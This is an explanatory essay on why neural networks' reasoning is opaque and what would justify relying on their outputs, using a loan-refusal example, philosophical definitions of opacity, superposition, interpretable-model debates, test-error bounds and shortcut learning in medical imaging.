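# Opaque Reasoning in Neural Networks and What It Would Take to Justify Their Outputs

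## What does it mean for a network's reasoning to be opaque, and for its output to be justified?

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general structure, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit many examples. Neural networks now read medical scans, predict the shapes of proteins, answer questions in ordinary language and score credit applications. Often nobody, including the people who built the network, can say how a particular input led to a particular output. This is usually called opacity. It matters because people act on the outputs, and someone who cannot follow how the network reached an answer needs some other reason to accept it.

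Take a loan application. The applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults on earlier debts. A bank runs these facts through a neural network, which returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that she will fail to repay. Her number is 0.8. The bank refuses everybody above 0.5, so it refuses her, and she asks why the refusal should stand. (The case follows Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), who in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* leave the threshold as an unspecified *t*; 0.5 is just a convenient value.)

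The bank's staff could answer her by printing out the arithmetic, by telling her that her defaults counted most against her, or by showing her that most past applicants with scores like hers failed to repay. These answers sound alike, but only the last gives her any reason to think the refusal was right, and she might fairly reply that she may differ from most of those applicants.

### Inside the network

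The network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the applicant's data and the last holds her score. Each neuron after the first layer multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight (a number attached to that connection), adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as passing on the sum if it is above zero and zero otherwise. The number it passes on is its activation. Programmers don't assign meanings to the layers between the first and last. After training, some pattern of activations in these layers may come to stand for something like "unstable finances". Such a pattern is called a representation.

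Training sets the weights. A training program feeds in the data of a past borrower, compares the score with what that borrower did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, usually on small batches of borrowers. Inference is the use of the trained network on a new applicant, during which the weights stay fixed and only the activations change. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, write that a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions. A credit model can be far smaller and still have more weights than anyone can keep in mind.

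### A trace, an explanation and a justification

A trace is a record of the computation complete enough for someone to check or rerun it. For the refused applicant, it would contain her data, every weight, every activation and the final output of 0.8. Nothing about neural networks stops a bank from keeping one. Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that every step of inference is explicit, and that one could in theory print them all.

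A complete record of a network's computation would not explain its output, because an explanation is an account a person can understand of why the output came about. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, with no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it.

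A process may remain opaque even to someone who can follow every step. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a computer simulation's steps and has checked that they are correct. Beisbart thinks she may still not grasp which earlier facts were the reason for which later ones, or be able to say what would have happened if some step had gone differently. This is less convincing for neighbouring steps in a neural network, where each activation follows from the layer before by a known formula, but it still holds for steps that are many layers apart. Someone with Susan's powers could recite every activation behind the 0.8 and have no idea whether one default instead of two would have got the applicant her loan. She could rerun the network with one default to find out, which would be useful, but she would still have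 to work out why the output differed.

Explanations can also exist without traces. A common method, LIME, makes small changes to an applicant's data, collects the network's score for each altered version, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. It needs no access to the activations. Another method, SHAP, splits a single score into contributions from each fact about the applicant. In Tajouri and colleagues' example, the average score is 0.4, low income adds 0.2, the recent defaults add 0.3, and the stable job subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.8.

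The applicant can follow that sum, but it doesn't show whether the defaults *ought* to add 0.3. For that she needs a justification, meaning a good reason to accept the output as true or to act on it. An accurate explanation can even be a reason to doubt the output. Søgaard describes a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric comes in with bushy eyebrows and disturbed breathing at night, she diagnoses sleep apnoea. Søgaard uses the story to show that people's reasoning is hard to see into as well. But if the eyebrows led Mary to her diagnosis, then "because of his eyebrows" explains it accurately and gives Eric good reason not to rely on it.

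Justification without explanation seems possible too. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data have found a high fraction of them highly accurate. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that, given this record, it seems fair to say that we are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. This justification doesn't require knowing how the network reached any of its predictions. The view that reliability alone can justify believing such outputs is called computational reliabilism, and it has opponents.

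A last variation on the loan case shows how all three differ. Suppose the two defaults belong to another customer with the same name. A trace would still record the arithmetic perfectly, and the SHAP sum would still account for the score as accurately as before, but the refusal would have no justification because the bank used the wrong person's history. The trace could still help expose the error, because it includes the input, which someone could compare with the applicant's real file.

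### Four meanings of "reasoning path"

People who ask for the path from input to output may want quite different things:

- The recorded computation, which is the trace at inference: all the numbers, in order, with no indication of which ones mattered.
- The causal mechanism, meaning the parts of the network that made the difference. To know it is to know what one could change inside the network, and how the score would move as a result.
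- The written chain of thought. The credit network produces a number and no text, so it has none. A language model given the same file might write several paragraphs about income and debts before recommending a refusal. Those paragraphs are themselves output, and they may or may not match the mechanism that produced the recommendation.
- The training history: the data, the order in which the training program used them, and the updates that left the weights as they are.

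Søgaard uses a medical example to distinguish the training history from the rest. A doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer. Only the second defence relies on the cases that shaped the doctor's judgement. A bank could likewise point to the applicant's defaults, or to the past borrowers whose defaults taught the network to give defaults so much weight.

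The ambiguity does practical harm. A vendor that displays a model's written reasoning and a bank that archives every activation might both advertise that customers can "see how the decision was made", but neither has shown the mechanism that produced the decision.

### Definitions of opacity

The philosophical debate about opacity began with computer simulations. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These elements are roughly the parts that bear on whether one can rely on the result. If the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible, the process is *essentially* opaque. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

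Beisbart questions what counts as an element. If we divide the loan computation coarsely, say into one step for each layer, an engineer can know something about every step. Nobody can know every step if we divide it into single multiplications, but then it is doubtful that each multiplication is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by counting a process as opaque if nobody can survey all the steps of its justification, which Beisbart takes to mean checking them by hand. Susan is the counterexample, since she has checked everything and still does not understand. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems better for neural networks because they range from toy models with a handful of weights to systems with trillions, and because research can make a network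 somewhat less opaque without making it clear.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the subject up differently, by what one might know about a program:

| Kind of transparency | What one knows | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Which algorithm, or set of high-level rules, turns inputs into outputs | The rule by which the network weighs debts against income |
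| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | How the layers and weights put the rule into effect |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data | What the computer did with this applicant's file |

Each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal that fault. The other customer's defaults are the same sort of fault. Creel disagrees here with Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process into steps would also bring an understanding of the whole. Her counterexample is the neural network. Given the input and the weights, one can trace each neuron's response to a new image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A trace therefore provides a good deal of run transparency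 but adds little functional transparency. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, extends Creel's scheme, saying that networks also lack structural transparency, because if nobody knows which algorithm a network has learned, nobody can say how its weights implement it.

Søgaard wrote with neural networks in mind, and his pair of definitions is the easiest to apply to them. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the output it does for a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights came from its training data. He has a nice argument that inference-opacity does not depend on a network's past. Training starts from random weights, so there is a tiny chance that the random draw alone produces exactly the weights that another network reached by training. The two networks would be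 identical and so equally hard to read, though one of them has never seen any data. Conversely, a network with only two weights can be perfectly readable while nobody can say how thousands of examples, in an order nobody wrote down, pushed those weights to their final values. (Søgaard traces inference-opacity to size and training-opacity to learning from small batches whose order matters.)

None of these definitions covers secrecy. If the bank used a three-line formula and refused to publish it, the applicant would know just as little about how the decision was made, but publishing the formula would fix that. Opacity as Humphreys, Creel and Søgaard define it remains even after the bank has disclosed everything to experts.

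Beisbart's October 2026 encyclopedia entry reports that specialists still find it hard to say why a system gives a particular answer, and why some models do so well on new data. It also says that the epistemology of AI, the study of what people can know and understand by using these systems, is not yet an established philosophical field.

### Believing the score and acting on it

The network outputs a number, and the bank uses that number to refuse the applicant. Tajouri and colleagues insist that most so-called decision systems only produce recommendations, which people can follow or ignore. The applicant's question therefore has two parts: whether it is reasonable to believe that she has an 80 per cent chance of defaulting, and whether it is reasonable to refuse her.

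Evidence for the belief would include correct data about her and a record of accuracy for scores near 0.8 among people like her. Justifying the refusal takes more, because the network does not set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability of default, *G* what the lender gains on a repaid loan and *L* what it loses on a default. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). A lender that gains as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default should refuse applicants who score above 0.5. A lender that loses nine times as much as it gains should refuse those above 0.1. The first would lend to an applicant with a score of 0.3 and the second would refuse him, though both assign him the same probability of default.

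Whether a bank is justified in acting on a credit score also depends on more than money. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender in credit scoring. A bank might have no right to act on a score that relies on such data, even if the score is accurate.

People can also have good reason to act on an output without being justified in believing it. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. This persuaded them that some connection existed, and an analysis of the network pointed them to three geometric quantities to investigate. They then formulated a conjecture, and any proof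 of it would not depend on the network. Duede concludes that opacity is a problem chiefly where people treat outputs as findings or base high-stakes decisions on them. The bank is in that position because no later proof will replace the score as the basis for its decision.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think that people in the applicant's position want the reasons that justify the decision. They think giving these reasons takes some explanation of the decision, but not a full account of how the system works. Górski similarly locates justification in legal, procedural and social norms outside the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that an algorithm that can help people understand why its decision is correct serves them better than a transparent one.

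This last position has a gap, because the reasons offered could be good yet have played no part in producing the output. That may not matter for this one refusal, since a good reason to refuse is good wherever it came from. But it matters for the next thousand applicants, because nothing ensures that the network's scores for them will depend on the reason the bank gave.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is mainly concerned with the thousand applicants. It reserves the word "justification" for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone who might be subject to it, and treats individual cases as matters of recourse (what the applicant could change to get a different result) and contestation. This division is partly reasonable, because applicants lack the statistical training to assess a model's reliability, and developers and authorities should bear the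 burden of showing it. But a model that is reliable across a population can still be wrong about the refused applicant, who asked about her own case. If "justification" can also mean good reason to accept or act on a single output, we can at least still ask whether her refusal was justified.

Belief and action may be harder to separate than the formula for the threshold suggests. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* considers doctors who use an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Such systems are often very accurate, but the paper argues that opacity can still undermine the doctors' *knowledge*, because the system might malfunction, they cannot check its output, and the stakes are high. On this view, a level of accuracy that is enough for knowledge when little is at stake could be too low when a patient's treatment depends on the answer. An alternative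 view is that the doctor knows the risk but should still look for confirmation before acting on it. The two views differ about what knowledge requires, but on both, the doctor should look for an independent way to tell whether the system has gone wrong for this patient.

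## Why do networks learn representations so well and yet resist reading?

Programmers who wanted a computer to find cars in photographs once had to write the features themselves, such as a routine for edges, perhaps another for circles, and a rule about circles underneath a box. Neural networks are instead trained with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating which way to adjust every weight. Neurons in the middle layers have no targets of their own. Their weights shift towards whatever helps the later layers produce the right output, so the middle layers learn features that no designer chose.

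Some of these features are easy to recognise. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Wheels low in the picture and windows above them raise its activation, and the same parts in the opposite positions lower it. A wheel feature is useful for buses and bicycles too, so the network only has to learn wheels once. This reuse is a large part of why layered networks learn so well.

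Training scores only a network's output. By that score, a neuron that responds to wheels is no better than one that responds to a mixture of wheels and cats' faces, provided later layers can separate the two. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that we have no general warrant to assume that a network's hidden neurons and weights have meanings. The inputs and outputs do, because people assign them meanings such as income or probability of default, and in a simple regression nearly every other term has a meaning as well. Duede compares networks to highly idealised models, like those that reproduce the flow of a fluid using particles on a grid, even though the grid doesn't correspond to anything in the fluid.

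### Why there is no single place to look

If each neuron stood for one concept, ten neurons could represent ten concepts. If each concept is instead a pattern across all ten, even neurons that are only on or off allow 1,024 patterns. In this scheme, called distributed representation, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Related concepts can also share parts of their patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

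A network can work equally well whether or not a person can read its neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to "recent defaults" and another to "low income". If the representation is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both facts. Once the next layer is adjusted to match, the network's outputs are exactly the same and no information is lost, but neither neuron has a simple meaning any more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation like this to show that a neuron with mixed responses doesn't prove that the network is short of space. Mixed neurons can also arise by accident from the random starting weights, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in real networks.

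In the rotated example, a reader who knew the angle could simply turn everything back. That stops being possible when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. (A feature here is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer of two neurons has two dimensions.)

### Three features in two neurons

Take three facts about a loan applicant: recent defaults, low income and an insecure job. Two neurons have to store all three. Give each fact an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

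- recent defaults: (1, 0)
- low income: (−0.5, 0.87)
- insecure job: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an applicant by adding up the arrows of the facts that apply to her. To read a fact back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that fact's arrow (the dot product), then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Facts that apply | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
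| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Defaults and low income | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one fact active, the readout is perfect. Any two arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so the other two facts read −0.5 and the ReLU sets them to zero. The applicant from the loan example has defaults and a low income but a stable job, so two facts are active, as in the second row. Each reads 0.5 instead of 1 because the other subtracts 0.5. A decoder designed for at most two active facts could restore the full values. No decoder can recover the facts in the third row, because the three arrows cancel and an applicant with all three problems looks identical to an applicant with none.

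The first neuron's value is 0.5 both for the refused applicant and for someone whose only problem was a half-strength default. Telling the two apart requires the values of both neurons and the directions of the arrows.

Training can settle on such a leaky arrangement because most features of the world are rare. If three features are each active in one case out of a hundred, independently of one another, two or more coincide in only about three cases out of 10,000. (The three facts about borrowers are poor candidates for sharing, because they are common and tend to occur together.) Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for two on/off features in a single neuron, where one feature pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. If each is active with probability *p*, a ReLU readout fails only when both are active, and the expected squared error is 2*p*². Reserving the neuron for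 one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and when *p* is 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces these arrangements without help. Others had speculated about superposition, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of compressed sensing, but the team knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. They trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

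A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* feature directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Computing with features packed this closely takes more resources than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result for certain families of logical tasks, where the number of new features that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute grows no faster than *m*²/log *m*, where *m* is the network's width.

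We are less certain how much of this happens in large language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlap in the final layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. These models must fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. The part of the models' error that depends on width fell nearly as fast, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with 1 in the toy model.

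This is decent evidence that the final layer is crowded, though some overlap was unavoidable with so many tokens, and randomly chosen directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/width. It is much weaker evidence about the middle layers, where nobody has a list of the features. Toy models also suggest that a network may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. A researcher who fails to find a feature may be using the wrong decoder, or the feature may be absent.

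How much information can be recovered from a layer depends heavily on the decoder. In the example with two features in one neuron, the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, but the best linear readout never captures more than half of either feature's variance. Linear readouts are a standard tool for testing what a layer contains, but a poor result from one doesn't show that the information is missing.

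### How the routes multiply

Even if we knew what every feature in every layer meant, we would still have to work out how the features combine to produce the output.

Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads that copy information from one position in the text to another. Each layer adds its results to a running total, so a signal can also bypass a layer's heads. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied stripped-down transformers with only attention heads between input and output. They showed that multiplying out such a model's equations gives a sum with one term for each route a signal can take from input to output.

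In a network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, a signal can skip each layer or pass through one of its heads. That gives 13 options per layer and 13¹² routes in total, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Inspecting them all at one per second would take more than 700,000 years. This count treats the positions each head copies from as fixed, but they depend on what earlier heads have done. It also omits the layers of ordinary neurons that real language models have between the attention layers.

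We might not need to inspect every route. Only 9,649 of them pass through two heads or fewer, and if those accounted for nearly all of the network's behavior, the task would look manageable. In the two-layer model that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed, routes through two heads in succession contributed little, but the researchers suspected that such routes matter more in larger models.

An older result on image networks is also mildly encouraging. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied a 110-layer network grouped into 54 blocks. A signal can enter or skip each block, which gives 2⁵⁴ possible routes. Most of the training signal came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep, though these aren't necessarily the routes that determine a particular output. Veit and colleagues also found that deleting almost any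 single block caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, whereas deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. Such redundancy makes a network more robust but harder to read, because removing a part and seeing no change doesn't show that the part was unused.

The effects of different routes through a network can also cancel out. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues split a network's output into contributions from individual routes, neuron by neuron. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output and a baseline. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they picked a neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". Many of its 16,384 routes to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled, so the neuron would have seemed irrelevant to anyone who looked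 only at its total effect.

The same study gives some grounds for optimism. A small fraction of the routes closely reproduced the neuron's pattern of effects, and the team's search method found the strongest of about 10²⁸ routes in a 12-layer network without examining the rest. But the method produces a list of unlabeled chains of neurons, so researchers still have to find the circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable step) and work out what they do.

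### Søgaard's test of five suspects

So far, opacity seems to come from mixed neurons, crowded features and sheer numbers. To isolate the cause, Søgaard takes five properties that people have blamed for opacity and adds each to a model that everybody agrees is readable. If the model becomes opaque, the property is *sufficient* for opacity. His readable models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if–then rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each fact about a case separately and combines the results. He tests separately for inference-opacity and training-opacity.

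| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can follow a million nested rules, but in Naive Bayes each weight still comes from a simple count over the data |
| Continuity (values vary smoothly) | No | No | Naive Bayes already uses continuous probabilities |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and a ReLU is no harder than a tax threshold |
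| Instrumentality (internal quantities have no assigned meaning) | No | No | A rule about mass is clear even though mass is volume times density |
| Incrementality (learning from small batches in some order) | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result | The final weights depend on a sequence that nobody can read off them |

If he is right that inference-opacity comes from a network's size, popular remedies such as rounding its weights to a few values or replacing its smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear ones won't make it readable unless it also gets much smaller.

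Size does seem to be enough to make a model opaque, but the word "opaque" covers too much. A credit model that adds up a million weighted facts is opaque by his test, because nobody can take it in at once. Yet a bank could tell any applicant exactly how removing one default would change her total, because a default has the same effect for everybody. In a deep network, the effect of a default can depend on every other fact in the file. This makes the network hard to read in a way that the credit model isn't, even though both are too big to survey. A test that adds one property at a time to a small model can't detect this difference.

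Søgaard anticipates the objection that the properties together make networks opaque. He replies that many networks lack one or more of them, and that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, however it was trained. He offers the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. Whether this is right depends largely on how we measure "small". Take the rule "multiply *x* by 1 − *x*, then by 4", and apply it fifty times to a starting value between 0 and 1. The rule has a single fixed number, but tiny changes in the starting value grow until they dominate the result, and nobody could look at a starting value and say why the answer came out above a half. Søgaard could fairly respond that fifty rounds make a long computation, but then the relevant size is the number of interacting steps, and the number of weights is only a rough guide to that.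 He partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that a deep network can sometimes do with few weights what a shallow one needs exponentially many to do.

His treatment of instrumentality is the least convincing part. Mass is a compound quantity, but we already understand it. A fairer test would add a node like "if 0.4 × age − 1.2 × income + 0.8 × defaults is above 0.3" to a small decision tree. We could compute it and say which changes would flip it, but we might have no idea what it stands for. Whether that counts as knowing "why" depends on whether we want to predict the model's behaviour or, as we often do for justification, to judge whether its grounds are good.

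Size also matters for training-opacity once a network's training history has been stored. Søgaard says that training is accessible only with that history. Storing it would help, but the record would be a trace of perhaps millions of updates, each dependent on the ones before, and somebody would still have to turn it into an explanation.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

If size is the main obstacle, one remedy is to keep the large network and describe it with a smaller one. Søgaard compares this to summarising a book, where a shorter summary leaves out more or gets more wrong. Engineers can also shrink the large network itself, often removing 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small drop in performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

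The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions we should use a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and we could use it on its own. An unfaithful explanation is wrong for some cases, and the person affected can't know whether hers is one of them. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, like those in a credit file, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She argues more generally that many different models usually fit a dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and when there are enough of them, at least one is likely to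 be simple.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well on data from Florida. Anyone can read the whole list in a few seconds and object to it, for instance because it treats young men more harshly than young women. But people sometimes read too much into this example. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and the fact that simple rules match it does not show that they would match the best neural network one could train on the same data.

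Broader comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, found that collections of decision trees beat neural networks on medium-sized datasets. That removes one reason to use a neural network, but a collection of hundreds of trees is also too big to read. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, give more direct support. They compared seven kinds of additive model, in which one can plot each input's effect separately, with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, reported that a pretrained transformer outperformed the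 previous best methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A lender can't assume that a readable model will always be as accurate as the alternatives, but it can easily train one and compare.

Images and language are different, because a single pixel or word has little meaning on its own and the model has to build features from many of them. Rudin points to image classifiers that identify a bird by matching parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. The final matching step is readable, but an ordinary network still computes the features that determine which parts count as similar. Nobody has built a readable language model that can answer questions or write programs nearly as well as large transformers.

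The opacity of these models may be part of what makes them good. Liu, Liu and Gore found that among toy models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower error, and they suggest encouraging it in language models. If that works, training for accuracy at a given width will also make the features harder to separate. Shi and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into a larger number of more sparsely connected ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks the neurons became less mixed and accuracy rose, and the same widening also improved several image classifiers. The two findings are compatible, since superposition lets a network make do with less width and Kong and colleagues added width. Perhaps the apparent trade-off between accuracy and readability is partly a trade-off between readability and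 the resources a wider network needs. But a wider network still has a great many neurons to read, even if each is cleaner, and nobody has shown that this approach would make a large language model readable.

A bank that wants to score loans with an opaque network ought to show that the network beats the best readable model on the bank's own applicants, and by enough to matter. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes has no readable alternative to compare it with, so it needs some other kind of evidence to justify relying on a summary.

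## What does a statistical correlation leave unjustified?

The usual evidence for an opaque network is a test score. Before training, the bank sets aside the records of some past borrowers. Afterwards, it runs the network on those records and counts the mistakes. If the network gets 600 out of 10,000 wrong, its measured error is 6 per cent. This is probably close to its true error, which is the rate it would show across the whole population from which the bank drew those borrowers.

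A theorem that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 puts a number on "much". Let *m* be the measured error, *e* the true error and *n* the number of test cases, each of which counts as 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. The proof uses exponentials, which turn a large deviation into an enormous number that can't occur often without raising the average. For one case and any positive number *s*, the average of exp(*s*(case − *e*)) is at most exp(*s*²/8). The cases are independent, so the averages multiply, and for all *n* together the limit is exp(*ns*²/8). If *m* exceeds *e* by ε or more, the combined exponential is at least exp(*sn*ε). A positive quantity can reach a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, which here is exp(*ns*²/8 − *sn*ε). The best choice of *s* is 4ε, and this gives exp(−2*n*ε²). Allowing for deviations in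 both directions doubles it:

P(|*m* − *e*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

With 10,000 cases, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.0136. So the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of 6 per cent.

This formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a network with a trillion weights gets the same guarantee as a three-line rule, and the guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand either one. People who dismiss test scores as mere correlation tend to overlook how strong this guarantee is.

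The guarantee weakens a little if the bank tries 1,000 networks on the same borrowers and keeps the best, because the margin grows to about 2.3 points. It weakens much more for people like the refused applicant. If only 100 of the test borrowers had a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults, the margin for that group is 13.6 points. The theorem also covers only new cases from the same distribution as the test cases, however many there are. A million test cases would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but the guarantee would still cover only the population that used to apply for loans.

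### A shortcut that scores 98 per cent

Suppose the bank trains its network on equal numbers of borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. Nearly all the defaulters came through one broker, and nearly everybody else applied directly, so guessing from the broker alone gives the right answer in 98 per cent of cases. Payment history gives the right answer in 90 per cent. Then the broker starts serving all kinds of customers, and guessing from the broker is right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Payment history is as good a predictor as before. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. They use the term shortcut for a feature, like the broker's name, that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with that answer.

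Combining both clues would not give even a good network partial protection. If the clues err independently, the broker's name multiplies the odds by 49 and payment history by only 9, so the best possible combination follows the broker's name whenever the two disagree.

| What the clues indicate | Share of test cases | Accuracy on the test | Share of new cases | Accuracy on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
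| Same answer | 88% | 99.8% | 50% | 90% |
| Different answers | 12% | 84% | 50% | 10% |
| All cases | 100% | 98% | 100% | 50% |

The network now refuses applicants with clean histories who come through the broker. It states 84 per cent confidence in each refusal, but nine out of ten of these refusals are wrong. A network that ignored the broker would be right 90 per cent of the time both before and after the change, but the bank would have rejected it because it scored eight points lower on the test. This is consistent with Hoeffding's theorem, which bounds the error rate only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test.

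### Hospitals in the pixels

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) surveys cases of this kind from many fields. In a well-known example, networks that recognise cows on grass miss them on a beach. The paper recommends testing networks on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works.

Medicine provided a worrying early case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team trained a network on images from both and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.931 on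 new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

Ranking patients by hospital alone achieved 0.861 on the combined test. A network could easily do this, because a separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from either source. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients. When they gave one hospital about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the internal score rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana.

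People often tell this as a story about a network that collapsed in a new hospital, which isn't quite right. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, so in Indiana it did about as well as it ever had *within* a hospital. The 0.931 had been inflated from the start by comparisons *between* hospitals. (Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes its figure imprecise.)

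DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used tools that highlight the influential parts of an image and found that apparently accurate detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The detectors failed in new hospitals. Many early datasets took their COVID-19 images and their healthy images from different places, so anything that identified the source also identified the disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists these factors as side markers, annotations and image borders. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital isn't enough, because a detector that relies on a shortcut will still pass if that hospital happens to mark its scans in the same way.

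Larger and more general models still pick up such signals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models pretrained on images of tissue and found that all of them strongly represent which medical centre an image came from. When the models mistook one cancer type for another, they tended to confuse images from the same centre. This pattern of mistakes is the more important finding, because encoding the centre is harmless if nothing downstream uses it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 pathology models, none of which was fully robust.

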